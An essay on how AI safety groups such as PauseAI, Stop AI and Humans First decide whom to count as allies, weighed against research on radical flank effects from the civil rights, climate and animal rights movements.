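# How the AI Safety Movement Polices Its Coalition Boundaries, and What This Does to Its Influence

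## The AI safety movement and the lines it draws

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, institutes, funders and campaign groups that try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its concern with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, sets it apart from most other critics of the technology. Its members agree much less about remedies. Some work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, while others want governments to stop those companies altogether. They also disagree about whom to count as an ally, such as whether a research institute can work with protesters who break the law, or whether a campaign can take money from an AI company's staff. These choices affect how much the movement can achieve. It faced them more often in 2025 and 2026, because it began to recruit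 far outside its old circles.

### Who makes up the movement

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces the movement back to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later became alarmed because he had found no satisfactory way to make such a system safe. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum that still hosts much of the movement's internal argument. Most of the movement's money came from effective altruism, a philosophy and a network of people who use evidence to try to do the most good they can. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made AI risk an official grantmaking area in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it, mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient also pays for some of the journalism about the movement.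 It funds Justen's employer and is the main funder of Transformer, a newsletter that follows the campaign groups closely. Both disclose this funding.

A good part of the movement works for the companies it worries about. Anthropic began in 2021 when seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leadership to take safety seriously, and many of its safety researchers come from circles close to effective altruism. Some employees have also appealed to governments over their employers' heads. By September 2026 nearly 1,400 AI workers had signed an open letter urging the US government to pace the development of automated AI, according to a private citizen's petition, Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*

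The organisations outside the companies differ mostly in how much they want to stop. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI smarter than humans. Its members are best known for civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, want a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes how an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic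 control. Every leading company has long since trained more powerful systems. PauseAI US campaigns for a pause in the United States under its own leader, Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist.

ControlAI wants legislators to prohibit superintelligence and, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, lobbies members of parliament directly rather than holding demonstrations. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to pause for six months, now advertises to the general public in favour of regulation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. It has also agreed to deliver to lawmakers the signatures that Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by popular video creators, is collecting for "a global slowdown through international agreements". CAIS also helped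 to set up Humans First, which now organises conservatives against AI companies and new data centres. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes the group's chair, Amy Kremer, as a veteran of the Tea Party and of Donald Trump's campaigns. Humans First's written demands are fairly mild, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) summarises its letter as a call for careful regulation.

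### From the inside game to public campaigning

For most of its history, the movement tried to persuade a few powerful people. Its members took safety jobs at AI companies, advised governments and wrote for think tanks, which they came to call the inside game. UnHerd (2026) attributes their reluctance to campaign partly to a worry about being taken seriously. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the inside game with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired staff from leading companies to test their models.

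Several of those gains were fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. The opposition had also become much richer. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who do not. Public support looked like a resource the movement had barely used to counter this money. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, concluded in 2025 that most AI safety advocacy was "disconnected from broader public energy". That energy arguably existed. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%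 two years earlier.

Public campaigns soon followed. In September 2025 activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, some outside AI companies' offices. NPR reported that month that Nate Soares of MIRI was taking the argument about extinction to a general audience with a co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Kaste, 2025). The Decoder reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers, had signed a statement against building superintelligence without "strong public buy-in". Early in 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) began an advertising campaign in five American states with a budget of up to $8 million. The people it featured included Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, a sign that the message had broadened well beyond extinction.

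By the autumn, the campaigners had allies outside AI safety. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for 20 October 2026, listed a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March as partners alongside AI safety groups. PauseAI marched through London on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout at around 1,000, while *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (Haberler, 2026) reported hundreds. Two weeks later, the environmental group Extinction Rebellion held its own AI march. Legislators had also started to act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent systems.

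The movement's public campaigns did not replace its work through insiders. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups still get far too little of the field's money, though Gates founded one such group and is not a neutral judge. Others in the movement think campaigning to the public is a mistake. The writer Anton Leicht expects a popular movement to end up promoting misguided proposals and to tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Even people who welcome the new allies have to deal with how different they are. FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side, after figures like these endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The newspaper added that such allies do not necessarily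 share the movement's most extreme fears.

### Four kinds of boundary

In *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences*, the sociologists Lamont and Molnár (2002) define symbolic boundaries as "conceptual distinctions made by social actors to categorize objects, people, practices". They distinguish these from social boundaries, which appear as unequal access to resources and opportunities and as stable patterns of who associates with whom. A symbolic boundary can become a social one only once people widely agree on it.

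The AI safety movement has both kinds. A blogger who calls Anthropic a hypocrite draws a symbolic line. Justen reports that people in Yudkowsky's circle tend to share the blogger's view, while people around Coefficient Giving are more likely to see Anthropic as the cautious company that might prevent a catastrophe. Because of this disagreement, the line has had limited practical effect, and people still move between the movement and the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The movement enforces its line against violence much more strictly. CAIS hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025, but quickly parted with him after an old remark surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

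Boundary policing is how members of a movement decide and enforce who counts as an ally, for example by condemning someone, expelling them, or refusing to sign a letter with them. A purity test is a belief, affiliation or act that people must accept or avoid before members will treat them as allies. Letting someone in is also a boundary decision, and it can harm the movement as much as keeping someone out.

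The usual explanation for why movements exclude people is solidarity, since people act together more readily when they know who "we" are. Gamson's *Messages of Exclusion* (1997) complicates this explanation with two cases. The International Lesbian and Gay Association expelled the North American Man/Boy Love Association, and the Michigan Womyn's Music Festival excluded transsexual people. In both disputes, symbolic exclusion did not match who took part in practice. Gamson concludes that such fights are best understood as public communication and depend heavily on the setting in which people communicate. On this reading, an expulsion is addressed at least partly to outsiders, and judging whether it worked requires knowing which outsiders it reached.

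The AI safety movement draws lines of at least four kinds. They often overlap in practice, but they raise different problems.

| Boundary | What decides who is in | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | What people do, or are willing to defend | PauseAI does not allow its members to engage in illegal activity (Transformer) |
| Beliefs and demands | What people think about AI, or what they ask for | PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions (Transformer) |
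| Money and employment | Who pays or employs them | Humans in Control, a grassroots group that Gates founded, accepts gifts from employees of leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives |
| Party or cause | Which political side or other campaign they belong to | Humans First launched in March 2026 with a left and a right wing, and became a purely conservative group in April (Transformer) |

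The PauseAI US rule separates beliefs from demands. A person who cares only about copyright or jobs can join, but has to support a pause. Other groups could instead require members to share a fear of extinction and leave the remedy open.

### What influence can mean

Whether a boundary helps depends on what one hopes to gain from it, and "influence" covers at least five outcomes.

Public support is the easiest form of influence to measure and probably the easiest to overrate. In FLI's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", but few people would disagree with that, and agreeing with it is very different from voting on it. Access to officials means that they take meetings, read drafts or lend their names, as when ControlAI persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. Influence over legislation goes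 a step further, and includes blocking laws as well as passing them. In July 2025 a coalition that ran from Bannon to Sanders helped to defeat a proposed federal moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for a period of years. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

A law's content is a separate matter from its passage. A coalition can win a statute on chatbots or data centres that does nothing about loss of control, and so achieves little of what much of this movement wants. The last outcome, company conduct, can change without any law. Safety researchers inside AI companies have persuaded their employers to devote significant computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

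Different people control each of these outcomes, so a single boundary can raise one and lower another. An example from outside AI is Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. Yet Social Change Lab credits the protests with a huge rise in attention to insulation, which more moderate groups then turned into policy changes. It is hard to prove that one campaign caused a policy, and this assessment comes from researchers who see promise in protest. If they are right, a movement that kept every disruptive group out would have protected its popularity but achieved less.

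A group that admits everyone with a grievance about AI can send more people to legislators' offices, but those people may ask for the wrong thing. Humans in Control lists among its own risks that volunteers might push for policies that do not reduce the dangers it was set up to address, and it tries to prevent this with training and community agreements. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, doubts that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups could hold together, and cites data centres' water use as a subject on which the two sides can barely agree on the facts.

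Aligning with one party can win a group trust on that side but lose it people on the other. Kremer defends the conservative turn of Humans First by arguing that organisers achieve nothing unless their own members trust them, and by July 2026 Kremer was meeting lawmakers in Washington. But Joe Allen, the conservative writer who had helped to conceive the group, left over the split into right and left. The change also failed to satisfy critics on the right, whose attacks, if anything, grew sharper.

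Decisions about money and employment mostly involve a conflict between influencing company conduct and keeping public credibility. A safety researcher who refuses to work for an AI company gives up any chance to change it from within, but one who accepts may help the company look careful while it builds ever more powerful systems, which critics call "safetywashing". Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, drew this lesson from the oil companies' record on climate change: "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative."

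## How a radical group changes support for its moderate allies

Disputes over tactics are often about reputation. A policy institute that refuses to appear with people who block doors may fear that the public will think worse of it for doing so. Researchers have tested whether such fears are right. They use the term "radical flank" for a group whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of others in the same movement. The radical flank effect is the change this group causes in support for its moderate allies. It is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it.

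According to Haines's *Radical Flank Effects*, whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outside audiences find its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. The same organisation can therefore seem radical to one audience and moderate to another, or stop seeming radical when a more extreme group appears.

### From seeing one group to supporting another

Suppose someone reads about activists who blocked a motorway, and then about a charity that lobbies for the same cause. The reader's opinion of the activists, usually a poor one, affects their opinion of the charity. The charity can look more reasonable than it would have on its own, because the reader compares it with the activists (contrast), or more extreme, because the reader groups the two together (assimilation).

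That judgement affects how much the reader identifies with the charity, meaning how similar they feel to its members. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more easily with a group that seems reasonable. People who identify with a group are more willing to donate to it, sign its petitions or attend its events. Expectations about other people may also increase support. A reader who expects others to dislike the blockade may expect them to prefer the charity, so supporting it feels more normal.

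Contrast and assimilation can happen at the same time, and researchers mostly observe the net effect. They also have to measure support for the radicals, the moderates and the cause separately, because a blockade could make the activists involved less popular and a moderate charity more popular without changing opinion on climate policy.

### Women's groups and civil rights donors

Freeman (1975) gave an early description of this pattern in the American women's liberation movement. One branch of the movement consisted of formal organisations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW), which lobbied and brought court cases. The other was a loose network of thousands of small groups without official leaders. After a women's strike in August 1970, NOW's chapters often grew by 50 to 70 percent. Many of the new members preferred NOW to the small groups because it was easier to find and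 "seemed more respectable". The small groups also helped NOW by raising new issues, which NOW later turned into resolutions and campaigns.

This is suggestive, but it is hard to know how many women joined because of the comparison and how many joined because NOW was easy to find. Freeman also distrusted the labels "reformist" and "radical", because many groups known as radical mainly did educational work, while some groups known as reformist had a platform that would have transformed society.

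In a 1988 book, reviewed by Morgan (1990) in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines compared the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Moderate organisations' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, which was also on the radical side, fell after 1965. Haines concluded that radicals had increased the moderates' funding. White supporters kept supporting the movement when more militant groups appeared, but gave to organisations they found easier to accept, including some that had once looked radical.

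Haines similarly argued that when officials had to choose between moderate and radical demands for legislation, they chose the moderate ones. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met long-standing demands of moderate organisations.

The evidence on funding is weaker than its reputation. Morgan points out that Haines had to estimate 46 percent of the income figures or leave them blank. The argument also relies on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers having frightened donors and officials into supporting the moderates, but neither group is among the seven whose income Haines analysed. Even complete figures would not show whether the radicals increased the moderates' funding. The causation could run the other way, since activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning attention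 and money.

### An experiment that separates tactics from demands

Random assignment gets around this problem. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical demands and, independently, moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Any difference in how participants rated the moderate group had to come from what they had read about the first group.

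The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The moderate demand was better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and the radical one was an end to all human use of animals for food and other products. Activists using moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins, while those using radical tactics blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers or meat producers.

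The climate experiment was preregistered and had 1,656 participants. It introduced them to a group called Climate Action Today, which wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group was Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

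Support for Global Warming Warning averaged 73.15 on a 100-point scale among participants who had read about radical tactics, against 69.31 among those who had read about moderate tactics. Participants in the radical-tactics condition were also more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions (53.13 against 48.88). The intermediate steps were consistent with a contrast effect, as these participants saw Global Warming Warning's own tactics as less radical (14.94 against 19.14) and identified with it more (59.02 against 53.78). In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale with radical tactics and 5.01 without.

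Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The full breakdown shows that the demands mattered little.

| What participants had read about the other group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
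| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical demands had no statistically detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. In the animal rights experiment, they slightly raised identification with the moderate group, but in the climate experiment they changed none of the outcomes. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements because groups write their mission statements to make themselves look good.

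Radical tactics and radical demands both reduced support for the radical group itself. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut its support from 3.94 to 2.99. Radical demands cut it about twice as much, from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical tactics did not seem to hurt the wider cause, since participants who had read about them were no less favourable to animal rights or climate policy in general. Party affiliation did not change the radical group's effect on support for moderates.

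Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favours contrast, because participants learned about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily see the differences. Someone who hears about a blockade in spring and a charity in autumn might remember only that climate activists behave badly. Once the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought the moderate climate group was with other people, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support for it was negative, which suggests that some assimilation of this kind occurred alongside the contrast even in the experiment. The researchers also measured identification but did not manipulate it, so the claim that identification produces support, and not the reverse, depends partly on earlier research.

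### Attempts to find the effect again

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, had already run two experiments when Simpson's results came out. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. The main comparison was between a peaceful group paired with another peaceful group and the same group paired with a violent one.

The British study had 485 participants and concerned a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. It paired a peaceful group with either a second peaceful group or a violent one, which harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard during its demonstration. Support for the first group averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect in Simpson's experiments.

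In the American study of 455 people, which was about a campaign against fracking, the gain mostly disappeared. Support for the peaceful group was 3.83 beside a violent group and 3.56 beside a peaceful one, a difference that could be due to chance. The violent group did look worse beside a peaceful one, with support of 1.91, compared with 2.70 beside another violent group. Dasch and colleagues note that people who cared more about the environment gave the peaceful group significantly more support when the other group was violent. But the effect on these sympathisers was not significantly different from the effect on everyone else, so this is weak evidence that the effect is confined to sympathisers. Another possible reason the studies differ is that the American article described the two groups as halves of a movement that had split over tactics, which may have made them harder to separate.

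In the British study, participants supported the peaceful group more when its companion was violent, even though they also rated it as slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08). That fits poorly with the usual account of contrast. Simpson's participants, however, saw the moderates as less extreme. If both results are right, a moderate group can gain support without first looking more moderate, perhaps because people want to side with someone other than the violent group.

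A replication did not find the large British effect. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.86), and chance alone would very often produce one at least that big. Identification did not change either. Participants rated the violent group as much more radical, so they evidently noticed the violence.

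Kane's sample was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. It would have needed roughly 1,600 people to have the same chance of detecting one as small as Simpson's. The replication therefore gives good reason to doubt that a violent flank helps moderates by half a standard deviation, but hardly any reason to doubt a small benefit. The samples also differed in nationality, and the British one had more women and more conservatives.

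### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes a test with real groups, which have a history, instead of invented ones that participants have to read about. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25 motorway around London by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the campaign and 1,415 of the same people again afterwards.

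Over that fortnight, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The COP27 climate summit was taking place at the same time and could have caused the rise. However, the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth most, while their support for climate policies did not increase with their awareness. Social Change Lab takes this as a sign that the protests had their own effect, since enthusiasm from COP27 should have raised support for the policies too.

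That inference is reasonable but not certain. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have seen more of the protesters and probably more of the established climate organisations too. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have encouraged the direct comparison that Simpson's team worried about. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the survey as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Since Simpson led the earlier experiments, the survey is not an entirely independent confirmation of them.

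The survey also gave a sign of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with less support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with more support among those who identified strongly with it. The pattern was clear in people's overall levels of awareness, but much weaker and not statistically significant in how their views changed over the fortnight. The protests may therefore have hardened sceptics, or hardened sceptics may have been paying more attention to the protests. If the polarisation is real, a moderate group could gain supporters while its policies become harder to pass in places where sceptics hold the deciding votes.

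Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) later combined opinion surveys with an analysis of media coverage in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. They concluded that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, and had forced politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. They found its effect on support for the climate movement more ambiguous.

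### Studies that found no gain, or a loss

The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, found that extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. It used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, almost three times as many people as Simpson's two experiments combined. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme actions.

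*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,698 people in Germany saw one of three versions of a news report about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version, the activists demonstrated in a park. In the other two, they blocked the street beside it, and in one of those a driver attacked them. The blockade lowered approval of the action from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, but it left support for the activists' demands unchanged. It also did not change how people felt about Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group, or how likely they were to vote for any major party.

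The German participants may already have made up their minds. Almost a quarter of those who read about the protest in the park later said that the activists had blocked the street, presumably because they expected climate activists to do that. The sample, which Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and an email list, also leaned left. Even so, the result suggests that one more news story about radicals may do little to help or hurt the reputation of a moderate group the public already knows.

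Radical groups lose support in nearly every experiment, but researchers disagree more about whether their cause loses support too. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and anti-abortion campaigns. Participants gave less support to movements that used extreme protest actions, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause. Feinberg and Willer later ran the 2022 experiments with Simpson, which found no such drop in support for the cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes newer research suggesting that extreme protests may raise concern about climate change while turning people against the protesters.

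Evidence from elections and street violence is more discouraging for radicals. Dasch and colleagues summarise several such studies. Wasow found that violent protests by Black Americans in the 1960s shifted public discussion from civil rights towards social control, and moved white voters towards the Republicans. Farrer and Klein found that the Green Party won fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage, even though the party pursues its goals through elections, not sabotage. In Barcelona, an unexpected riot reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. But in at least one case, in 2020, conservatives living near a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests seem to have become more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals.

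Votes are a harder test than survey answers because voting has consequences and many voters would never choose to read about an activist group. But these studies lack random assignment, so places with sabotage or riots may differ from other places in ways that also affect how people vote.

The effect is closer to zero for movements that try to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Chenoweth and Schock found that armed flanks had no significant overall effect on the success of mass nonviolent campaigns. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (Tompkins 2015) found that radical flanks made state repression more likely and more severe, and that fewer people took part after the repression, though the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress. These campaigns differ greatly from lobbying over AI in a democracy, but they show that a radical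 flank can harm moderates in ways that opinion surveys would not detect.

### When the effect turns negative

Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of research on radical flank effects found that radical groups usually either strengthen or weaken moderates, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. Many studies in the review found a positive effect. Violence is the main warning sign. When radicals use it, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely", and the backlash often reaches the moderates too. Moderates can benefit even if the public doesn't like the radicals, but the public has to find the radicals' concerns understandable and believe they have not crossed a moral line.

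The large French experiment and the German one are hard to reconcile with the idea that radical groups usually change support for moderates. Violence also doesn't always hurt moderates in experiments. In Simpson's experiment, the radicals threw stones at cars and the moderates still gained support, probably because participants knew exactly who had done what. After a real riot or arson attack, people often don't know which organisation was responsible or whether the moderates approve, which makes assimilation much easier. The participants were also reading about violence, not living near it.

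Tactics short of violence can also cross a moral line. The media researcher Hendrik Meyer told the University of Hamburg that road blockades may be a moral transgression in Germany, as violence is elsewhere, because they attack the "sacred cow" of the car. The target may therefore matter as much as the level of disruption. After an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no association between awareness of the group and lower support for climate policies. It suggested that this was because the activists had blockaded oil depots and caused less trouble for ordinary people.

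### Radical demands with lawful tactics

Participants in these studies judged climate, animal rights and other campaigners, so any lesson for AI groups is an extrapolation. PauseAI demands a pause but keeps to the law, so its closest match is the radical group in Simpson's experiments that made radical demands but used peaceful tactics. The presence of that group did not clearly increase support for moderate groups, but it did not reduce it either.

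This is mildly reassuring for a think tank that wants safety testing or transparency rules and worries that a call for a pause will make it look extreme. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that demanding a pause will make modest regulation seem moderate, which activists often call shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as acceptable. In Simpson's experiments, a group's more radical demands did not make the moderate group significantly more popular, and they made the radical group considerably less popular. PauseAI therefore has reason to worry about how the public will react to its demand.

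The real effect could differ for several reasons. One is that many people may see a pause as moderate rather than radical, particularly in countries where most of the public already wants more regulation of AI. A pause on training new models would leave existing ones in use, whereas ending all use of fossil fuels within a year would disrupt almost everyone's life.

The audience also matters, because members of the public in an experiment rate how much they like a group, while legislators have to choose between bills. A legislator under pressure to do something about AI could prefer a testing requirement because the alternative is a ban. Haines saw this kind of influence in the civil rights laws, but these experiments did not test it. A group with radical demands can also help its allies without making them look moderate by contrast, by developing ideas that they later adopt, as Freeman's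 small groups did for NOW.

Stop AI, which has blockaded OpenAI's offices, is a better case for examining the effects of radical tactics. PauseAI is moderate by comparison and could gain support from the contrast, but it could also lose support if the public doesn't distinguish between the two. Both groups protest in public and want AI development to stop in some form, and most people have probably heard little about either. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radical and moderate groups apart. On that view, AI safety groups have less to gain from a radical flank than Friends of the Earth did, at least until they are better known. Stop AI's choice of target may help them, since blocking a company's door inconveniences far fewer people than blocking a motorway.

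Simpson and colleagues suggest that flank effects might also cross into neighbouring movements, because most people have only a vague idea of where one movement ends and another begins. Extinction Rebellion became famous for disruptive climate protests before it marched about AI, and some people may now judge AI campaigners partly by what they remember of the group.

Moderate groups can try to reduce such confusion by publicly rejecting the radicals, which the moderates in Simpson's study never did. An Austrian experiment has tested this tactic. AI safety groups had to decide whether to try it after the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

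## When moderates condemn radicals, and when opponents tie them together

The Austrian experiment is the most direct test so far of whether moderates gain by condemning radicals. *They're going too far* asked 1,407 Austrian adults, none of them activists, about two invented climate groups, KlimaJetzt ("ClimateNow") and the moderate KlimaAlarm ("ClimateAlert"). The study adapted its material from Simpson's climate experiment, so KlimaJetzt either marched peacefully or damaged property. It added a response from KlimaAlarm, which either endorsed KlimaJetzt's actions or distanced itself from them.

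The table gives average support for KlimaAlarm, with higher numbers meaning more support.

| What KlimaJetzt did | KlimaAlarm endorsed it | KlimaAlarm distanced itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 3.84 | 3.72 |
| Radical tactics | 3.96 | 4.60 |

When KlimaAlarm distanced itself from the other group, participants supported it much more if that group was radical than if it was moderate. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, more than three times the effect in Simpson's experiments. When KlimaAlarm endorsed the other group, the difference was so small that it could easily be due to chance. Participants' willingness to act on KlimaAlarm's behalf followed the same pattern.

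The researchers predicted, and registered in advance, that people would see a group that rejects radicals as less radical itself, identify with it more for that reason, and therefore support it more. Participants' answers were consistent with this prediction, but the researchers only measured the intermediate steps and did not manipulate them, so the order of cause and effect remains partly an assumption.

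Condemning the other group did not help when that group was also moderate. KlimaAlarm gained no support by distancing itself from peaceful marchers, and participants rated its members as less warm (4.05 versus 4.43). This matters for the AI safety movement because its members often criticise allies who have broken no law.

The experiment had no version in which KlimaAlarm stayed silent, as most organisations do most of the time, so it can't show how much better a condemnation is than saying nothing. Simpson's moderates said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little. The participants also had no reason to doubt KlimaAlarm's statement, because the group had no past, donors or enemies. Real organisations have all three, and their opponents can use them to argue that their distance from the radicals is fake.

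### A model of the gain and the loss

A moderate group's gain depends on how many people can tell it apart from the radicals. Suppose that a share *s* of the audience sees only one group. These people blame the moderates for what the radicals did, and their support falls by *A* points (assimilation). Everyone else sees two groups and compares them, and their support for the moderates rises by *C* points (contrast). The average change is then:

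change in support = (1 − *s*)*C* − *sA*

Simpson's climate experiment suggests that *C* is about 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. The value of 10 for *A* is an assumption, so the results below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real group.

| Share of the audience that sees one group | Change in support for the moderates |
|---|---|
| 0% | +3.8 |
| 10% | +2.4 |
| 20% | +1.0 |
| 28% | about 0 |
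| 40% | −1.7 |
| 60% | −4.5 |

The gain vanishes when *s* equals *C*/(*C* + *A*), which here is 3.8/13.8, or about 28%. *A* would probably be larger after a worse act. If it were 20, the gain would vanish at 16%. Lowering *s* also helps more when *A* is larger. Persuading ten percent of the audience that the groups are separate is worth 1.4 points when *A* is 10, and 2.4 points when it is 20. A moderate group therefore has most reason to condemn the radicals after the worst acts, as long as people believe the condemnation.

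The model is crude. Simpson's 3.8 points already include any assimilation in the experiment, so the pure contrast may be larger. Many people will also have heard of neither group. And *s* may differ between audiences. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. When coverage of Last Generation's protests rose, support for Fridays for Future rose in the articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments at right-leaning ones. The pattern did not hold over longer periods. A group that needs votes from both parties could therefore gain support on average but lose it among the people it most needs to persuade.

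### PauseAI's rule and the founding of Stop AI

PauseAI ruled out breaking the law before anyone had threatened an AI company. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in the group, wanted to chain themselves to the doors of OpenAI and block the way out. PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Elmore as saying, "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

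PauseAI US enforces its rule in detail. In a statement that circulated with WIRED's report on a later threat to OpenAI, it said volunteers must sign a commitment to nonviolence and to following the law. Organisers check the signs at protests and reject any that could suggest violence, such as those showing blood. They also assign a volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

Stop AI treated much of the movement as an opponent. Transformer reports that one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and shouted abuse at a speaker who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stop AI also criticised Yudkowsky on social media, although he wants to halt the same technology.

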